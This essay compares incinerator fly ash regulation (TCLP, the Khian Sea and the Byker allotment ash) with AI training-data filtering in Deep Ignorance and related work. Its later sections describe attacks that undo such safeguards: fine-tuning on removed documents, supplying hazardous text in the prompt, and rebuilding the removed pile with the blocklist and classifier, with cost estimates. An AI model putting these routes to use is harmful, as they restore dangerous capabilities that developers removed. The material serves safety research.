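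Twenty-five days after the ruling, EPA provisionally allowed plants to test combined ash if they mixed it inside the combustion unit. It did so in a memorandum to its regional offices, *Implementation Strategy of U.S. Supreme Court Decision* (Herman and Laws, 1994). EPA's formal interpretation, *Determination of Point at Which RCRA Subtitle C Jurisdiction Begins* (1995), followed in February and placed the start of jurisdiction at the exit of the combustion building. Section 3001(i) exempts the "resource recovery facility", and EPA took this to mean the building that houses the furnace, together with the connected equipment that cleans the gas. Nearly 80% of American waste-to-energy plants already combined their ashes, typically by carrying fly ash on enclosed conveyors to a water tank where it joined the bottom ash. These plants could continue doing so and test only the combined ash as it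 left the building.

A plant's layout affects how its ash is tested. If a plant collects its fly ash in containers outside the building, the fly ash and the bottom ash leave at two points, and the operator must test them separately. Two plants could produce identical ash and get different test results because only one has an enclosed conveyor.

DeLong estimated in 1994 that transporting, treating and burying hazardous ash would cost $232 a ton. Ash came to about a quarter of the weight of the waste, so if all of it were hazardous, the cost of burning a ton of waste would rise by $58, roughly doubling the average price of $56. Fly ash made up about a quarter of the ash, so if only the fly ash were hazardous, the extra cost would be about $14.50. Mixing the fly ash with the rest of the ash could avoid that cost too, but if the mixture failed the test, the operator would have to treat all of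 it as hazardous.

Some members of the public objected that EPA was reviving the exemption the Court had just struck down. Combined ash tended to pass the test, so fly ash that would have failed by itself could go to an ordinary landfill. EPA replied that separate testing would change little, because a plant could treat failing fly ash on site and then send it to the same landfill. The plant would not need a hazardous-waste permit if it kept the ash for no more than 90 days. But separate testing might require plants to rebuild their conveyors and storage, which state and industry representatives expected to cost several million dollars per plant. Ash can also collect in as many as 20 places in one plant, and a strict reading might have required a test at each.

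This reply omits an important difference between treating fly ash and only mixing it. Treatment with phosphoric acid, for example, can bind lead in a form that dissolves less easily, while mixing alone leaves the fly ash unchanged. Plants may also treat ash inside the building before testing it, but a plant that can pass the test by mixing has less reason to do so.

EPA's argument about what happens in the landfill is stronger. If both ashes go to the same landfill, a test of the mixture better represents what will lie there than a test of either ash alone. EPA also cited studies of landfills that took only incinerator ash, where metals in the liquid draining from the ash were below the test's limits. Rules from 1991 already required municipal landfills to monitor groundwater and clean up any leak. Wetting fly ash and mixing it with bottom ash also keeps down dust that workers and neighbours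 might otherwise breathe.

That argument holds only while the ash stays in the landfill. Some groups worried that ash might be used in road base, building blocks and pavements, and wanted EPA to ban or strictly control such uses. EPA answered that the country reused well under 10% of its ash and that the new interpretation was unlikely to change this. It also rejected a looser reading that would have exempted everything inside the plant's property line, allowing an operator to bury ash that would have failed the test on its own land without testing it.

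### One test for every landfill

TCLP simulates only one setting, a municipal landfill. During the rulemaking before 1990, some companies argued that industrial waste rarely goes to such landfills and that large-volume wastes such as incinerator ash needed their own tests. Other commenters thought the scenario too mild, because an industrial landfill may contain solvents and stronger acids, with no household rubbish to dilute them.

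EPA had asked how someone might plausibly mismanage a waste and had picked the most dangerous realistic case. Testers of an open-weight AI model face a similar choice when they decide which modifications to try. EPA considered landfills that take only one kind of waste but judged them less risky, because the operator knows what is in them and nothing there rots to make acid. Only about 30% of municipal incinerators used such landfills for their ash. EPA also thought municipal landfills were typically more acidic than industrial ones. It refused to set a separate test for each destination because nobody can be sure, when a waste is produced, where it will end up.

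That last reply is a good reason to have a common test, but it doesn't show that one acidic liquid represents the worst case for every metal. Moore, a lawyer at EPA writing in a personal capacity, calls pH the dominant chemical variable in how inorganic substances leach, and describes studies comparing TCLP with the test it replaced. In a 1986 study of coal-plant wastes by Mason and Carlile, one acidic fly ash yielded more than fifty times as much chromium under TCLP (0.860 mg/L) as under the older test (0.016 mg/L). But in a 1987 study by Evans and Olsen, the older test extracted more chromium and arsenic from acidic fly ash. Coal ash isn't incinerator ash, but these studies show how much a result can depend on the procedure.

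The test's best-known weakness is arsenic. Later experiments found that TCLP extracts less arsenic from some wastes than real landfill conditions do. Arsenic and several other elements dissolve in forms that mild acid doesn't release well. Old landfills also tend to become less acidic and lose oxygen, and both changes can free arsenic over periods much longer than the test's 18 hours. A waste can therefore pass this acid-based test and still leach in a nearly neutral landfill.

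Moore's main complaint is that the list omits hundreds of toxic chemicals. EPA had proposed 52 substances in 1986 but dropped 13, mostly because it could not yet model how they changed as they moved through groundwater. EPA argued that a short list with high limits catches waste that is almost certainly dangerous without including harmless material, but such a list also lets more dangerous waste pass the test.

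In 1999, EPA's Science Advisory Board called for a review of the agency's leaching procedures, and EPA has since validated newer methods called the Leaching Environmental Assessment Framework. One method leaches portions of the same waste at a range of pH values, from strongly acidic to strongly alkaline. Another varies the amount of liquid, a third passes liquid slowly through a column of waste, and a fourth measures release from solid blocks. Together they produce a curve for each metal, which an engineer can compare with the conditions expected at a site. The methods cost more and do not by themselves yield a pass or a fail. They have not replaced TCLP for legal classification, and under EPA's *SW-846 Test Method 1311* (1992), a laboratory may not modify the TCLP procedure for that purpose.

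### Limits on content in Europe and China

European law puts more weight on what a waste contains. The EU's List of Waste always classifies solid waste from gas cleaning as hazardous. Fly ash has two entries, one hazardous and one not, and the choice depends largely on the concentration of hazardous substances in the ash. Under one criterion, ash is hazardous if it contains at least 0.3% (3,000 mg/kg) of a substance known or presumed to harm reproduction, a category that includes most lead compounds. The Beijing ash, with 1,144 mg/kg of lead, would fall below that limit but might be hazardous on other grounds. The precipitator ash that Bergman and colleagues analysed in Scandinavia, with 9,960 mg/kg, would exceed it whether or not the lead dissolved.

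EU law also forbids reclassifying hazardous waste as non-hazardous by diluting or mixing it to lower the concentrations of hazardous substances. An operator there couldn't reclassify hazardous fly ash by mixing it with bottom ash.

Under a separate limit for dioxins, waste has counted as contaminated with persistent pollutants since June 2023 if it contains 5 µg TEQ or more per kilogram, down from 15 µg. Such waste must normally be treated to destroy the dioxins, though the law allows exceptions for some incinerator ash, including permanent storage deep underground. The fly ash from the plant in southern China contained only 0.86 µg/kg, so the change matters mainly for plants with ash that contains much more dioxin.

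Europe also tests leaching, but later, when a landfill operator decides whether to accept the waste. The standard test uses water instead of acid, and the limits cover soluble salts, which the American TCLP does not measure. A hazardous-waste landfill may normally accept waste that releases up to 25,000 mg of chloride per kilogram. The Beijing ash was 18% chlorine by weight, about seven times that amount, and most of the chlorine was in soluble salts. Without treatment, the ash would probably be too salty even for a hazardous-waste landfill.

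China combines the two approaches. It lists fly ash as hazardous regardless of test results, but lets treated ash into municipal landfills if it meets a separate standard. The 2008 edition of that standard required less than 3 µg TEQ of dioxins per kilogram and less than 30% moisture. It also set leaching limits of 0.25 mg/L for lead and 0.15 mg/L for cadmium, measured with acetic acid at the same 20-to-1 ratio as TCLP. The lead limit was a twentieth of the American one. A revised edition replaced the 2008 one in September 2024.

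Tian and colleagues' washing process cut the lead in their leaching test by 95%, from 12.82 to about 0.7 mg/L. That is far below the 5 mg/L at which China classifies waste as hazardous, but nearly three times the 2008 limit for entering a municipal landfill. The landfill standard's test uses a different acid and twice as much liquid, so the washed ash would need a second test to determine whether it qualified.

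## Treated, stored and misplaced ash: the Khian Sea and the Newcastle allotments

A leaching test determines which landfill may take a load of fly ash, but someone still has to get the ash there and keep it there. This is easier because the ash collects in small quantities at a few known places. China's incinerators burned about 210 million tonnes of municipal waste in 2023 and produced an estimated 8.4 million tonnes of fly ash, according to *Recent Advances in Heavy Metal Stabilization and Resource Recovery* (2025). The country has just over 600 plants, so the average plant produced about 14,000 tonnes of ash a year, and each plant had a single operator responsible for it.

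But its dust and salt make it harder to control. Chloride from the salt combines with lead and cadmium and helps them dissolve. Even weak acid can quickly release 20–30% of both metals. The metals never decay, so a store has to last indefinitely.

Unlike raw household rubbish, ash can also pass for something useful, because it looks like soil or grit. A council in England surfaced garden paths with incinerator ash, and a ship's papers described similar material as fertiliser.

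### Treatment and storage

Operators can treat fly ash or store it in several ways, which differ in what they do to metals and to dioxins.

| Method | Metals | Dioxins | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | Stay, but leach less | Stay | Up to 40% more mass and volume |
| Chemical binding | Stay, but leach less | Stay | Little extra volume |
| Washing | Mostly stay, at higher concentration | Mostly stay | About 43% less mass |
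| Melting into glass | Some stay in the glass, some evaporate | Break down | 70–90% less volume; $141–494 per tonne in China |
| Cement kiln | Nearly all the cadmium enters the cement | Break down | $113–212 per tonne in China |
| Salt mine | Stay | Stay | No change |

Cement traps the ash in a solid block, but the block can deteriorate. *Recent Advances in Heavy Metal Stabilization and Resource Recovery* describes an experiment in which researchers wetted and dried blocks 180 times. Cadmium leaching from blocks with 10% cement then exceeded a Chinese landfill limit by about 41%, while leaching from blocks with 30% cement reached 84% of the limit. Metal leaching was roughly ten times as high after the cycles as before, so a block that meets the limit when new may exceed it later.

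Chemicals other than phosphoric acid can also bind metals. Adding 1% of one organic agent reduced leaching to 0.046 mg/L for lead and 0.21 mg/L for cadmium. The cadmium figure is still above the 0.15 mg/L limit for municipal landfills in China's 2008 standard. A mixture of three chemicals reduced cadmium leaching to 0.002 mg/L. Acid can still free some of the metal from chemically treated ash.

Washing removes salt but makes the remaining ash richer in metal. *Cadmium as the Critical Limiting Factor* tested this on ash from 11 Chinese plants. Three washes took out 97% of the chlorine but only about 12% of the cadmium and 19% of the lead. Because so much salt had dissolved, the cadmium concentration in the remaining solid rose by 43%. The wash water contained 57 to 114 micrograms of cadmium per litre, against a discharge limit of 10, so it needed treatment too.

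Plants wash ash mainly to prepare it for cement kilns, since chlorine damages cement. The kiln's heat breaks down dioxins, but nearly all the cadmium ends up in the cement, so the study recommends that washed ash make up no more than 0.5% of a kiln's raw material. At that rate, washed ash with average cadmium content would alone bring the mixture to about 1 mg/kg, China's reference limit. Treating all of China's fly ash this way would take about 950 million tonnes of raw material a year. Using ash in cement dilutes the cadmium but also spreads it through buildings where nobody tracks it.

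Melting the ash at 1,000–1,500 °C and letting it cool produces a glass that holds metals tightly. In one plasma furnace test, cadmium leaching fell from 1.85 to 0.01 mg/L and lead from 1.67 to 0.03 mg/L, but chromium rose from 0.77 to 13.16 mg/L. Cadmium leaching may have fallen partly because the cadmium escaped during melting, since other experiments drove off nearly all the lead and cadmium at just 900 °C. A melting furnace therefore needs its own filters, which collect a second fly ash. Some operators feed this second ash back into the furnace.

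Some European operators instead pack the ash in bags and store it in worked-out parts of salt mines. Rock salt lets almost no water through, so little water reaches the ash to dissolve the metals and carry them away. Storage doesn't make the ash any less hazardous, and it relies on the mine staying dry.

Few plants have to destroy the dioxins in their ash. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, requires this only above a concentration limit, commonly 15 µg TEQ per kilogram. *Global control of dioxin in wastes is inadequate*, by Petrlik, Kuepouo and Bell, cites measurements from 35 European plants with a median of 1.2 µg/kg and a maximum of 23.9. It also cites an estimate that 11% of European fly ash would exceed 5 µg/kg, which is now the EU's limit. Petrlik and colleagues, who work with environmental campaign groups, argue that these thresholds protect the waste industry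 more than public health. Plants can legally leave the dioxins in most fly ash, so its safety depends on where it goes.

### The Khian Sea

By 1986 Philadelphia was running out of places to put its incinerator ash, because landfills in four other states had refused it. The city had a $6 million contract with Joseph Paolino & Sons to take the ash away. Paolino hired Amalgamated Shipping, which planned to unload it on a man-made island in the Bahamas. The Khian Sea left on 5 September with 14,855 tons of ash, according to The Seattle Times' *Garbage ash that nobody wanted* (2000). Before it arrived, the Bahamian government announced that it had never given permission.

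Greenpeace's *Philadelphia Ash Dumping Chronology* records that Bermuda, the Dominican Republic, Honduras, Guinea-Bissau and the Netherlands Antilles also turned the ship away over the following year. Meanwhile the description of the cargo changed from "incinerator ash" to "general cargo" and then to "bulk construction material". When the ship reached Gonaïves in Haiti on 31 December 1987, its papers listed the cargo as "top soil fertilizer". Two brothers of a powerful Haitian colonel had signed a contract for it. The crew had unloaded about 4,000 tons on a beach when the government ordered them to reload it and leave, but they left without reloading it.

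The ship went back to Philadelphia but had nowhere to unload. It then sailed for Europe and Asia and was renamed twice. Amalgamated sold it for $10 to a company with the same president. In November 1988 it arrived in Singapore with empty holds, and the captain later admitted in court that the rest of the ash had gone into the Atlantic and Indian oceans. That was nearly 11,000 tons by these figures, and nobody can recover it.

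The ash's toxicity is disputed. A laboratory at the University of Exeter, working for Greenpeace, found lead, cadmium and dioxin in it. In 1995 the laboratory reported that parts of the pile held hazardous levels of the two metals and that some had moved into the soil. Philadelphia's environmental attorney, Patrick O'Neill, called Greenpeace's claims alarmist, citing tests by EPA and state agencies. Ken Bruno, who inspected the pile for Greenpeace in 1988, agreed that the ash's reputation was far worse than its toxicity. Bruno also found glass, foil and a readable scrap of a Philadelphia newspaper in it. An incinerator's filters would not normally collect such pieces, so the cargo must have included bottom ash. The case is therefore better evidence about custody than about the dangers of concentrated fly ash.

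Better testing would probably not have prevented the dumping. The ash may well have been fit for an American landfill, but it got ashore because it was falsely labelled as fertiliser, and the chain of contracts left nobody clearly responsible for getting it back. Philadelphia maintained that the problem was the contractor's. In 1993 a US court convicted two officers of Coastal Carriers, a company that had operated the ship, of perjury. According to Greenpeace, no court convicted anyone of the dumping itself.

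Two other voyages help to separate the effect of the material from the effect of custody. In March 1987 the barge Mobro left New York with 3,000 tons of ordinary rubbish and also travelled the Caribbean in search of a dump. It returned in July, and an incinerator on Long Island eventually burned the rubbish. The Khian Sea's owners didn't have that option, because their cargo had already been incinerated. But ash could be retrieved. In early 1988 the ship Bark took about 14,000 tons of Philadelphia's ash to the Caribbean and then to Guinea in West Africa. Guinea demanded its removal in May, and another ship brought ash back to the United States in July.

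The pile stayed in Haiti for 12 years. Its removal began with an unrelated investigation in New York City, where a commission set up to drive organised crime out of the waste trade was vetting Eastern Environmental Services. The commission found links to Paolino & Sons and made Eastern's licence conditional on helping to remove the ash. Eastern agreed to pay two-thirds of the transport cost, and Philadelphia contributed $50,000. Down To Earth's *Dump and forget* (1999) reported that an attempt in 1998 failed because the shipping contractor had nowhere in the United States to unload. The ash left Haiti in 2000, and that September it was on a barge off Florida, still without a landfill.

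The barge held 2,050 cubic yards of ash (about 1,570 cubic metres), which would weigh roughly 1,600 to 2,400 tonnes at a density of 1 to 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre. Either wind and water had carried away a large part of the original 4,000 tons, or the original pile was smaller than that. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Garbage Barge (Khian Sea)* says only that the ship unloaded "more than 2,000 tons".

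Haiti banned waste imports within weeks of the dumping. In 1989 governments adopted the Basel Convention, which requires an exporting country to get the importing country's consent before shipping hazardous waste. The same rule covers ash from household waste even if it isn't toxic enough to count as hazardous, so an exporter can't avoid the rule with a favourable test result. In 1994 the member countries agreed to ban shipments of hazardous waste from industrialised to developing countries. The United States had not joined the convention and opposed the ban.

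### The Byker ash

The Byker plant in Newcastle upon Tyne, in north-east England, burned fuel made from household waste to produce heat and power. Its licence required the ash to go to landfill, according to edie's *Environment Agency prosecutes city council for illegal ash dumping*. Instead, the city council spread about 2,000 tonnes of it in and around the city between 1993 and 1998, a minister told the UK Parliament (Hansard, 2002). Most of the sites were allotments, small plots that residents rent to grow food, where the council used the ash to surface footpaths. It also delivered ash to two riding businesses, whose owners had asked for it to surface exercise arenas.

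The ash was a mixture of fly ash and bottom ash. Pless-Mulloli, Edwards and colleagues (2001) report a median of 918 ng TEQ of dioxins per kilogram in 16 samples from the paths, with a range from 11 to 4,224 (*PCCD/PCDF and heavy metals in soil and egg samples from Newcastle allotments*). The median is about the level in the pure fly ash from the plant in southern China (858 ng/kg). But the metals were at levels typical of bottom ash, with a median of 579 mg/kg for lead, so anyone who tested only for metals could have mistaken the material for ordinary bottom ash.

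A small proportion of fly ash would have been enough to produce this result. Watson, in *Comments on the "Report on the analysis of PCDD/PCDF and Heavy Metals"*, written for a residents' group, gives 10,800 ng/kg for fly ash from a London incinerator and about 50 ng/kg for bottom ash. If Byker's ashes were similar, a mixture with 8% fly ash would reach the median. The level at one allotment site was 9,500 ng/kg, and Watson thinks the ash there was almost pure fly ash.

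At the median concentration, all 2,000 tonnes of ash held less than 2 grams TEQ of dioxins, under a third of what the Chinese plant's fly ash contained in a year. This small quantity mattered because the ash was on allotments where some gardeners kept hens, and the hens had access to it. Their eggs averaged 26 picograms (trillionths of a gram) TEQ per gram of fat, compared with less than 1 in supermarket eggs from hens kept in barns. Pless-Mulloli and colleagues calculated that eating one contaminated egg a day would raise a 70 kg adult's intake from 1.0 to 3.6 picograms per kilogram of body weight per day. A 35 kg child's intake would be 7.1. The World Health Organization recommended a maximum of between 1 and 4.

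The ash's effect on the soil was less clear. Dioxins in 18 of 32 allotments matched the pattern in the ash, and dioxin levels in nine allotments exceeded 40 ng/kg, the level at which German guidelines recommend limits on what people grow. Metal contamination was also widespread, but the researchers found no clear link to the ash, and one allotment that had received no ash had very high lead levels. Watson objected that the ash varied too much for a comparison of averages to rule out a link.

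The Environment Agency, which regulates waste in England, concluded that significant health effects were unlikely, although it estimated that people using the worst allotment it assessed might take in 15 picograms per kilogram a day, including their normal diet, which is above the UK guideline of 10. The estimate assumed unusually high exposure, and the guideline has a safety margin and applies to a lifetime, whereas the ash had been there for six years at most. Watson's main criticism was that the Agency had left out eggs, although an earlier draft had called them an important route. The Agency answered that nobody kept poultry at the six sites it assessed. That is a fair reason to leave eggs out at those sites, but the Agency's conclusion then doesn't cover the gardeners with the highest exposure. The Agency accepted that, on a precautionary view, the ash was not "fit for purpose" as path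 material at some sites.

The failure began when the ash did not go to the safe destination specified in the plant's licence. Mixing made the fly ash harder to recognise, and testing was inadequate. According to Watson, the Agency had not generally collected data on dioxins in incinerator fly ash. An American-style leaching test would not have helped, because the hens were eating the ash directly. Routine inspections of the plant also missed the problem. The Agency learned of it in August 1999, when a resident mentioned the paths while discussing something else.

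In April 2000 health officials advised people not to eat eggs or poultry from the affected allotments and to keep children aged two and under from playing there. The Agency brought 15 charges against the council and four against the plant's operator, Contract Heat and Power. The council pleaded guilty to two charges of knowingly using toxic ash on allotment paths, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Byker ash on allotments*.

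Unlike the ash in the oceans, the Newcastle ash was mostly recoverable. The council kept records of its deliveries, and it moved every deposit the Agency knew of to a licensed landfill. But the records were inexact. Hansard (2001) gives 30 tonnes for a site at Annfield Plain, while the answer a year later gives 11. The list also includes a path beside a school where inspectors found no ash. By March 2002 the Agency was testing a system to track ash after it left the plant, and intended to extend it to every municipal incinerator in England and Wales.

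## Deep Ignorance: hazardous documents removed from training data

Collecting batteries separately keeps their metals out of an incinerator, but the batteries still have to go somewhere. Developers who filter training data also end up with a separate collection of documents they judged too dangerous for a model to learn from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to know whether it would be hard to teach a dangerous subject to an open-weight model that had never read about it.

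Deep Ignorance used "biothreat proxy" knowledge, which is biology close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. A public benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), supplied the test questions, along with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

### The filter and the models

The first stage of the filter is a keyword search. A language model picked out specialised terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data.

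In the second stage, a small language model reads each document that the blocklist flagged and scores how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers trained this classifier on 198,184 labelled examples. The filter removed documents that scored above about 1%, including many that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material, including many scientific papers. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

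| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Proxy questions, options not shown together | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three rows. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering roughly halved the models' margin over guessing. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did little better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

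Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a smaller effect when it filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a medium-sized model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which erased about a third of its margin over guessing.

### Resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning

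O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a chosen subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions.

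This resistance depends little on the price of computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also expect text to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, EleutherAI therefore claims resistance against "data-scarce actors" and does not expect the filter to withstand unlimited good data.

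The 300 million token figure may not hold for other models and tests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The two results measure different things, and a model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing much faster than the facts. The models also differed in size, and the filters targeted different subjects.

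Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had more effect on larger models. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

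### How concentrated is the removed pile?

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe the Deep Ignorance filter as a classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall, which removes over 8% of the training data. Precision is the share of removed documents that really contain the target material. Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter removes, which makes it the equivalent of the transfer coefficient for ash. Dividing it by the pile's share of the documents gives the enrichment factor:

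E = 0.98 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 12

Proxy documents are thus about 12 times as concentrated in the removed pile as in the original data. Precision does not affect this ratio, but it does affect the estimate of how much proxy material the original data contained. The first column below shows what the figures would be if 44% precision held for the whole collection of web text.

| | At 44% precision | At 11% precision |
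|---|---|---|
| Proxy documents in the original data | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Proxy documents in the removed pile | 44% | 11% |
| Proxy documents in what remains | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Enrichment of the removed pile | 12 | 12 |

The second column is probably more accurate. In the original paper, the 44% is for the keyword blocklist, not the classifier, and comes from a labelled test set in which 36% of the documents were proxy material. Such material is much rarer on the web, so a larger share of what the blocklist flags there will be harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model judge about 75,000 web documents flagged by the blocklist, it counted only 11% as proxy material.

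Both columns assume that the blocklist catches 98% of proxy documents on the web, which nobody has measured. The test set was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The only general web pages in it that counted as proxy material were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so they can't be used to estimate how many it misses. If the blocklist caught only 80% of proxy documents on the web, the enrichment would fall to about 9.5, and at 11% precision the share of proxy documents in the remaining data would rise to nearly 0.3%.

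Even a small remaining share can be a lot of text. The first phase drew on 410 million documents, of which the blocklist removed about 35 million. By the second column's figures, about 4 million of the removed documents were proxy documents, and about 70,000 other proxy documents stayed in the training data. Such leftovers can matter. When Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish, the model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a little.

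A more precise filter would leave a more concentrated pile. A filter that removes 8.42% of documents can enrich the pile at most 11.9-fold, because at that point it has caught every proxy document. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much more selective version of the two-stage filter, which removed 0.94% of the web documents. They do not give its recall, but if it caught half of the proxy documents, its pile would be enriched 53-fold, close to the 65-fold enrichment of cadmium in Trondheim's fly ash.

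### Would the pile help an attacker?

Much of the removed text is useless to anyone planning harm. Random samples of what the weak filter removed from the second phase include a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from copying. Most of the relevant documents were already public as web pages or published papers. Someone looking for a particular fact would probably find it faster with a search engine than by going through 35 million documents, most of them irrelevant.

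Sorting is more valuable to someone who wants to retrain a model, because retraining takes text in bulk. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the 80,000 documents that the classifier had scored highest among those removed in the second phase. The models learned less from these than from the same number of tokens from the expert-labelled papers. The comparison favours the papers, since the test questions were based on them, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the gap to narrow if an attacker had all the removed documents.

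By this measure, the 24,453 papers that experts collected before any filtering are more dangerous than the documents the filter removed. All of the papers are about the target subject. If 1% of web documents are too, the papers are about 100 times as concentrated as the web, compared with 12 times for the removed documents. Building a good filter requires examples of what to remove, and those examples can be hazardous themselves.

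Protein models are a clearer case of the removed data being used to reverse the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out sequences from viruses. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, noticeably worse at tasks involving viral proteins. Fine-tuning it on the missing sequences cost $47 to $79 and restored its performance at predicting them. The cost rose with model size, so the same attack on a much larger model might be expensive.

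That price excludes the work of finding the sequences, which is small because public databases already label proteins by the organism they come from. Web text has no such labels. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors to filter theirs, or roughly $11,500 at the $4 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Anyone with the blocklist and classifier could collect similar documents from public web data for about that much. Keeping the removed documents secret therefore offers limited protection if the blocklist and classifier are available.

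### Storing, deleting and sharing the documents

O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". They printed a sample of 100 terms from the blocklist. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their viral sequences and their models, even though the sequences came from public sources. Their paper describes how they chose the sequences, with enough detail that a specialist could probably reassemble the set.

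AI companies have disclosed less about their filtering. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that developers who reported filtering did not describe their methods or how much data they removed. Chen and colleagues describe Anthropic's classifiers and results but not what happened to the flagged documents. No developer appears to have published rules on how long it keeps flagged documents or who may read them.

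Developers have reasons to keep the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi used some of the medical ones to strengthen the safeguard. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. At about a billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. EleutherAI suggests that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could also put the missing knowledge in a database for trusted users.

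A developer that has no such use for the documents can delete its copy, an option an incinerator operator does not have with cadmium. The originals stay online whether or not the developer filters its data, so filtering does not make them harder to control. Filtering does add the risk that a sorted copy leaks, but deleting the copy removes that risk.

Classifiers are harder to share than to build, because checking one normally requires dangerous examples. Anthropic faced this problem when developing a classifier for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and let the agency check the results. That classifier screens prompts, not training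 documents, but the same approach might let developers compare filters without exchanging the documents they removed.

### Supplied text and lost data

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of the proxy papers. The filtered models scored near chance on their own, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the models. An attacker with a copy of the removed documents could therefore let the model search them for answers instead of retraining it. If the model has web access, the attacker may not need the copy.

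Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's model, whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. The model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to be abusive.

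The blocklist had a precision of 11%, so it removed about 31 million harmless web documents, or 7.5% of the total. General test scores hardly changed, and EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

However, general tests can miss damage to subjects close to the filtered one. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, their largest model became clearly worse at biology questions but hardly changed on general ones. Chen and colleagues also found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and ordinary biology. Legitimate researchers in these fields would find a filtered model least useful.

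Rathi and Radford remove only single words and phrases, so the rest of each document stays in the training data and the model loses less of its useful knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with document filtering. The removed material would also be mostly fragments, which should be less useful to an attacker than complete documents. Shilov and colleagues propose keeping all the documents and confining what the model learns from the dangerous ones to a removable part of its weights.

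## Gradient-routed modules: dangerous knowledge gathered in removable weights

In ordinary training, every passage can change every weight in a model, so what the model learns about viruses gets mixed in with everything else it learns. Gradient routing limits which weights each passage can change. If text about viruses can change only a reserved group of weights, a developer can later delete that group and, ideally, lose only the knowledge of viruses. The reserved group is the closest AI counterpart to fly ash, because the developer deliberately concentrates the hazard in a small part of the model.

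### Choosing which weights may learn

After each prediction in training, the program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It uses these numbers, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. Gradient routing multiplies the numbers by a mask, usually 1 or 0, that depends on the text. A weight with a mask of 0 still contributes to the prediction but doesn't change.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in most of its layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one of the many channels that carry information between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words there.

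Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and suggest how it happens. Learning from the routed text creates features in the reserved area that also help predict related text. The model then makes smaller errors on the related text, so training does less to build the same knowledge outside the reserved area.

Absorption matters because a model trained on filtered data still learns from whatever hazardous text the filter missed. With gradient routing, some of that learning may go into the reserved weights and disappear when the developer deletes them.

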